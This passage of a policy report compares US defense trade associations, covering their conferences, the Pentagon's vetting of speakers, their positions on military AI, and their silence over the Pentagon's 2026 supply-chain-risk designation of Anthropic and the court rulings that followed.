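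The audience matters more than the price. Most people who stop at an Augusta kiosk are likely to work on military networks or sell to those who do. At AUSA the company would be one of more than 750 exhibits, about one exhibit for every 53 visitors if the advertised figures are right, and many of those visitors would have come to see drones and vehicles. AFCEA bans "active selling or order taking", and AUSA has a similar rule, so a stand pays for itself only through later business with the people who stop there.

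Before the 2025 Augusta conference, the Army Cyber Center of Excellence also published 11 problem statements for companies to answer. In one, it asked for AI that could imitate a capable enemy's methods, to train and test the people defending a network in the field. In another, it asked how machine learning could help soldiers jam unfamiliar radio signals without much new hardware. In a third, it asked vendors what made it hard to build AI into their products, such as cost, computing power or trust. Companies replied with short abstracts, which AFCEA published in a booklet, and the companies with the best abstracts presented them in a theater at the conference.

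Submitting an abstract is useful to a small company even if the abstract isn't picked, because the company learns what one part of the Army says it wants and can approach it with a specific answer instead of a general pitch. Small firms do take part. Jessica Dapelo Enterprises, whose founder was its presenter, had two entries in AFCEA's *TechNet 2025 Solutions Showcase* (2025). Large companies can submit more, though. The booklet lists 51 abstracts from 35 organizations, including five from ServiceNow and four from Peraton. Some are close to advertising. Armis, a security company, called itself "the industry leader" in using AI against cyber adversaries. A slot in the theater also doesn't guarantee a contract.

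Army buyers now work in a similar way outside the conference. Welch told the 2026 audience that the Army was preparing a "characteristics of need" document for intelligence, which would describe soldiers' problems broadly and let companies propose answers. Breaking Defense reported that the Army has begun issuing such documents in place of rigid requirements. They favor companies that understand the problem well, including small ones, but a vaguely stated need makes it harder for a losing bidder to tell why it lost.

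The company should exhibit at Augusta. It could also send someone to AUSA as a visitor, if the free registration that GovEvents lists covers contractors. The pavilion would make more sense in a year when the company has a finished product and needs to meet large contractors or field commanders. Augusta may not stay cheap, though. AFCEA's *Exhibiting Opportunities* for 2025 priced space in the conference's overflow tent at $52 a square foot for small members. For 2027 the price works out to about $69, a rise of nearly a third.

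### The Navy, new technology and the Pacific

WEST's main rival is the Navy League's Sea-Air-Space exposition, held each spring at National Harbor, Maryland. The two shows differ more in location than in subject. WEST is in San Diego, near the Pacific Fleet's ships and the command that buys the Navy's information systems. Sea-Air-Space is a short drive from the Pentagon and Congress, which suits the League's campaigning. A company's choice would depend on whether it sells to the fleet or to headquarters, but a large shipbuilder will feel it has to attend both. The League would also lose more than WEST's organizers if exhibitors left, because it gets most of its revenue from Sea-Air-Space.

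NDIA's Emerging Technologies for Defense conference competes more directly with AFCEA's TechNet Emergence, because neither is tied to a single service. NDIA planned its 2026 edition for September 9 and 10, in the convention center that AUSA would use a month later. NDIA's *2026 Emerging Technologies for Defense Conference & Exhibition* invites companies working on AI, autonomy and data analytics, as well as hypersonics, biotechnology and directed energy. A 10-by-10-foot booth with two full registrations cost members $3,100 and nonmembers $3,600. That is much less than at Augusta or AUSA, even after adding the $1,500 or so that NDIA suggests setting aside for furniture and carpet. An AI company could reach officials who work on new technology for less money, but fewer attendees would be looking for network software.

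TechNet Indo-Pacific and LANPAC, AUSA's Pacific land forces event, are both held in Honolulu and draw on the many American headquarters in Hawaii. LANPAC is usually in the spring and TechNet in the fall. AFCEA's event covers communications and cyber for all the services, while AUSA's focuses on armies, including allied ones. AUSA's *LANPAC 2026 Exhibit Sales FAQ* listed a booth at $5,100 for National Partners. Unlike the October meeting, LANPAC was open to nonmembers and sold space first come, first served. AUSA probably has to work harder to fill a hall so far from most of its exhibitors.

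The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up in 2021, has run a newer competitor, the AI+ Expo, in Washington since 2024. Unlike the associations, it has no dues-paying members, and it lets the public in for free. The Expo covers AI as a whole, including science, energy and education as well as defense, so companies that want to meet signal officers will find it a poor substitute for Augusta. It competes more strongly for AI developers that don't think of themselves as defense contractors and for senior officials who want to be heard beyond the defense industry.

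### The Pentagon's control over speakers

All these events depend on officials, and the Pentagon decides where its officials may speak. In July 2025 it suspended appearances at think-tank events and began vetting all outside engagements. It also pulled military speakers from the Aspen Security Forum and the Defense News Conference at the last minute. On September 15, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set lasting rules in a memo described by Axios' *Scoop*.

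The memo criticized past engagements for having "tended to canalize toward certain types of institutions". It gave priority to events with broad audiences and to organizations that behave "professionally", even if they disagree with the department. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, gave a different reason, saying vetting would keep the department from lending its name to events that "run counter to the values of this administration". His test could exclude the critics the memo promises to engage with. Because the memo doesn't define professional behavior precisely, officials can apply whichever standard they prefer.

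The rules may have helped the defense associations at first, because Aspen and Defense News, which compete with them for speakers, don't offer the Pentagon an exhibit hall full of its own suppliers. In 2026 the Army's acting chief of staff spoke at AUSA, and its senior cyber and procurement officials spoke at Augusta, so the department still approves of such events. It is harder to know how often the department turns down other invitations, because organizers have little reason to publicize a refusal.

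The rules still give the associations a reason to be cautious. If an organizer invited a harsh critic of the Pentagon to speak, generals could stay away the following year. The AI+ Expo faces a greater risk of this because a think tank runs it, but it could also manage more easily without the generals, since many of its visitors come for the technology companies.

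## What each association says and asks for on military AI

The associations report other people's views on military AI, publish their own analysis and sometimes ask the government for a policy. For example, INSA is asking for a policy when it answers a White House request for advice, but AFCEA is not when its magazine quotes a general who wants AI sooner.

Some of the associations' work is about getting AI into use faster, and some is about whether the technology is reliable, stays under human control and is used legally, including under the laws of war. The associations mostly ask for faster adoption. Safeguards come up more often in their reports and advice than in their requests.

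### AFCEA

AFCEA mostly reports on military AI, and its members regularly read about AI in its magazine, SIGNAL. It promotes SIGNAL to prospective members along with podcasts, webinars and committee work (AFCEA, 2026). The committees also write white papers, which are closer to analysis.

In September 2026, 25 years after the September 11 attacks, AFCEA's SIGNAL published *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*, an article on whether AI could help prevent another such attack. Before the attacks, the CIA knew something of al-Qaida's intentions and the FBI knew that some of its members were training as pilots in the United States, but nobody connected the two. The article quotes Lt. Col. Mark Bailey, who imagined that an AI system in 2000 might have linked the lead hijacker's repeated entries into the country to his suspicious contacts abroad. Bailey thought such a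 system "could have prioritized closer scrutiny", though it would not have provided certainty. He also warned of false alarms, which he hoped a person in the loop would catch.

Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, doubted that the intelligence community was ready to pool its raw data for AI to search. She pointed out that FBI files contain information about Americans that the CIA is not allowed to see in most circumstances, and that agencies are afraid of exposing their sources.

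David Cattler, a former NATO assistant secretary general for intelligence, asked what would happen if each ally used a different AI model and the models produced different conclusions from much the same data. NATO's 32 members have 85 intelligence and security services between them, and the alliance acts only when all members agree. Analysts who disagree can question each other about their reasons, but it is much harder to find out why two models' conclusions differ.

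Cattler said, "For national security purposes, I would caution more safeguards in the system," and added that speed does not necessarily mean success. His remark is the best evidence that AFCEA doesn't only promote faster adoption. He wanted a person to verify the results but didn't explain how that person would choose between two models.

But these are Cattler's views, and AFCEA did not adopt them by printing them. SIGNAL also covers officials who stress the opposite. AFCEA reported that at the Intelligence and National Security Summit a few weeks earlier, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited a mission's success to new uses of digital tools rather than to following doctrine. The experts in the September article are an Army officer, former officials and think-tank or university specialists. None speaks for a civil-liberties group or an AI developer, and none discusses the laws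 of war.

### INSA

INSA is the clearest case of an association asking the government for something on AI. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and INSA's AI subcommittee, whose members come from government, industry and universities, sent a response. According to INSA's *AI Subcommittee*, it recommended:

- a framework for cataloging AI capabilities, as part of making different systems work together
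- more training in AI skills
- "scalable commercialization pathways" to speed up innovation, meaning easier routes from a new product to wide use

All of these would help agencies adopt AI, and the last would also help the contractors that belong to INSA. An agency could use a catalog to find a tool it needs that another agency already has. This might save money, but the catalog would not show whether the tool works. INSA's summary of the response mentions no request for mandatory testing, limits on how agencies use AI or rules about human control.

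The subcommittee does take an interest in these subjects. Its first listed priority is to assess how the intelligence community can "safely implement AI", and its podcast series on the finished Action Plan has episodes called "Testing for Trust" and "Humans Still Required". One likely reason for the difference is that a testing requirement would take member companies time and money, which a podcast about testing does not. The White House had also asked how to keep American AI ahead without burdening companies, which encouraged answers about speed.

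INSA gave more attention to safeguards in an August 2025 paper on insider risk, the danger that an organization's staff will leak, steal or sabotage something, deliberately or through carelessness. INSA (2025) describes how AI could look for patterns in employees' behavior, including early signs that someone is losing interest in the job, and help investigators respond sooner. The paper, by INSA's Insider Threat Subcommittee, recommends strong human oversight, continuous checks that the model still works, cooperation between departments and clear privacy policies.

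Oversight matters here because most of the people an AI tool flags may be innocent. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, of whom ten are real threats, and its tool catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 109 people, and managers who treated a flag as proof would be wrong about roughly 100 of them. Investigators who treated a flag as a reason to look more closely would benefit from having 109 people to check instead of 10,000, but innocent employees would still come under suspicion for seeming bored or unhappy.

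INSA addressed this advice to organizations that run insider-risk programs. It did not ask Congress or the White House to require the safeguards, so an agency or contractor that finds human review too slow can ignore them.

### NDIA, AUSA and the naval associations

NDIA is better equipped than AFCEA to ask for policies. Advocacy is part of its mission, and its Emerging Technologies Institute (ETI) has researchers who can study a technology before NDIA takes a position on it.

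However, ETI also takes part in NDIA's commercial work. In the program for its 2025 emerging-technologies conference, NDIA (2025) credited the institute as part of the team behind the event, which included a hackathon, a drone swarm demonstration and one-on-one meetings between companies and officials. NDIA also thanked the Pentagon's research and acquisition offices and several of its AI offices, along with exhibitors and sponsors. This gives ETI's researchers unusually good access to the people who build and buy military AI. It also means that a study that found a technology unready could embarrass both the officials who help with the conference and the companies that pay for it.

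AUSA publishes Land Warfare Papers, longer studies of Army subjects by named authors. The Navy League's think tank, the Center for Maritime Strategy, publishes research and commentary on sea power. A signed paper on AI from either is evidence of what its author thinks, which may differ from what the association wants. The League itself campaigns for a larger fleet and the money to build it, so unmanned ships matter to it partly as a way of getting more ships.

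Of these associations, the Naval Institute comes least close to asking for a policy. In its magazine, *Proceedings*, one author can call for autonomous weapons while another warns against trusting them, and neither speaks for the institute. This makes the magazine a better place than a trade show to argue about human control, because authors don't need an exhibitor's approval and readers can reply in print. But the institute doesn't take a side, so the debate doesn't produce a recommendation for the Navy.

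### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a supply chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because its products could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The case is a good test of the associations' positions because it concerned both a contractor's rights and the limits of military AI.

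The dispute began over a contract. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values and that others are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

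Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department "will not let any company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, put the military's case more fully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he objected to a company that sells the military something essential and keeps control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure what it will do.

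Both sides worried about reliability. Anthropic feared a model would fail at a task it could not yet do well, and the Pentagon feared a model would refuse a task someone needed done. The Pentagon could have addressed its worry by buying from another company. The main legal question was whether it could also treat a disagreement over contract terms as a security threat.

The government's first announcements went much further than the formal designation. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About 90 minutes later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal notices reached Anthropic on March 4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that they covered only the use of Claude as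 a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

The Pentagon had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The dates and rulings below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, news reports and the trade associations' brief described below.

| | Supply chain security act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) |
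| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal appeals court, Washington | Federal district court, San Francisco |
| Early ruling | Refused to suspend the designation, April 8 | Suspended the designation, March 26 |
| Main ruling | Upheld it, 2–1, September 25 | Struck it down, August 27 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record of the government's evidence "slim." She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

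The majority in Washington found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, he had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Unpredictability alone doesn't justify singling out Anthropic, because every large AI model is unpredictable, including those the Pentagon kept buying. The majority's case had to rest on Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute.

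Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading fits the usual idea of such a risk better, because the term usually means a saboteur hiding what a product will do, and Anthropic had told its customer in advance what it would not allow.

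On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the designation upheld in Washington stays in force, but Lin's ruling leaves contractors free to deal with Anthropic outside the work the designation covers.

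Four technology trade associations opposed the designation in both courts: the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and TechNet. They did so through amicus briefs, arguments that outsiders submit to a court. Many of their members sell to the government and use Claude in their products or to help make them. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which all four signed, gives these reasons for setting the designation aside:

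- The Pentagon turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding, which threatens the way government has bought commercial technology for decades.
- It skipped steps that Congress requires, such as 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, so other companies can't rely on those protections either.
- The scope of the ban was so unclear that contractors spent weeks studying social media posts to work out whether they had to rebuild their products.
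- The Pentagon may have violated Anthropic's right to free speech by pressing it to change its product and punishing it for its views.

In their California brief, the associations warned that federal procurement could become "contingent on political favor rather than the rule of law", according to TechNet. The majority in Washington disagreed about the required steps and accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately for urgent security reasons.

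The brief defends a supplier's right to negotiate terms, not the particular terms that Anthropic wanted. None of the four reasons is that AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, so a company willing to sell AI for such weapons could sign the whole brief. Any of the six defense associations could have made the same argument without taking a side on how the military should use AI.

### Why the defense associations stayed out

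None of the six signed the trade associations' briefs or filed its own in the Washington case. None appears to have taken a public position in any other way, although some may have raised the matter privately with officials. SIGNAL's September article reported that the government had suspended Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, in June over security concerns. It did not mention the designation or the lawsuits, but the article was about intelligence sharing, so the omission proves little.

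Many people with backgrounds like those of the associations' leaders did speak publicly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former national security officials, and from former defense secretary Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology. Thayer filed the only brief it lists in support of the Pentagon. National security figures also signed a letter to the leaders of Congress's armed services committees, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces.

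The associations have not explained their silence, so the reasons can only be inferred. AFCEA's habit of not asking the government for things may have mattered more than tax rules. For a charity, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, which does not include filing a court brief. Two charities, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, signed a brief supporting Anthropic. AFCEA and INSA have even more freedom because they are business leagues.

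Divided membership is a more plausible explanation. Contractors that had built Claude into their products lost from the designation, while rival AI companies could gain the Pentagon's business. But technology associations whose members include Anthropic's competitors, such as Google, still urged Trump to reconsider in early March, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). The defense associations' division is harder to manage because many of their individual members work for the Pentagon, and criticizing the defense secretary would put those members in conflict with their boss.

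The Navy League and the Naval Institute may have stayed out of the dispute simply because it had little to do with their work. The League campaigns for ships, and the Institute would probably sooner publish articles on both sides than sign a brief.

Dependence on the Pentagon probably explains most of the silence at AFCEA, NDIA, AUSA and INSA. They need officials to speak at their conferences, and the Pentagon vets its officials' speaking engagements. The technology associations don't need generals to draw people to an exhibit hall, although their members also sell to the Pentagon and had plenty to lose by objecting.
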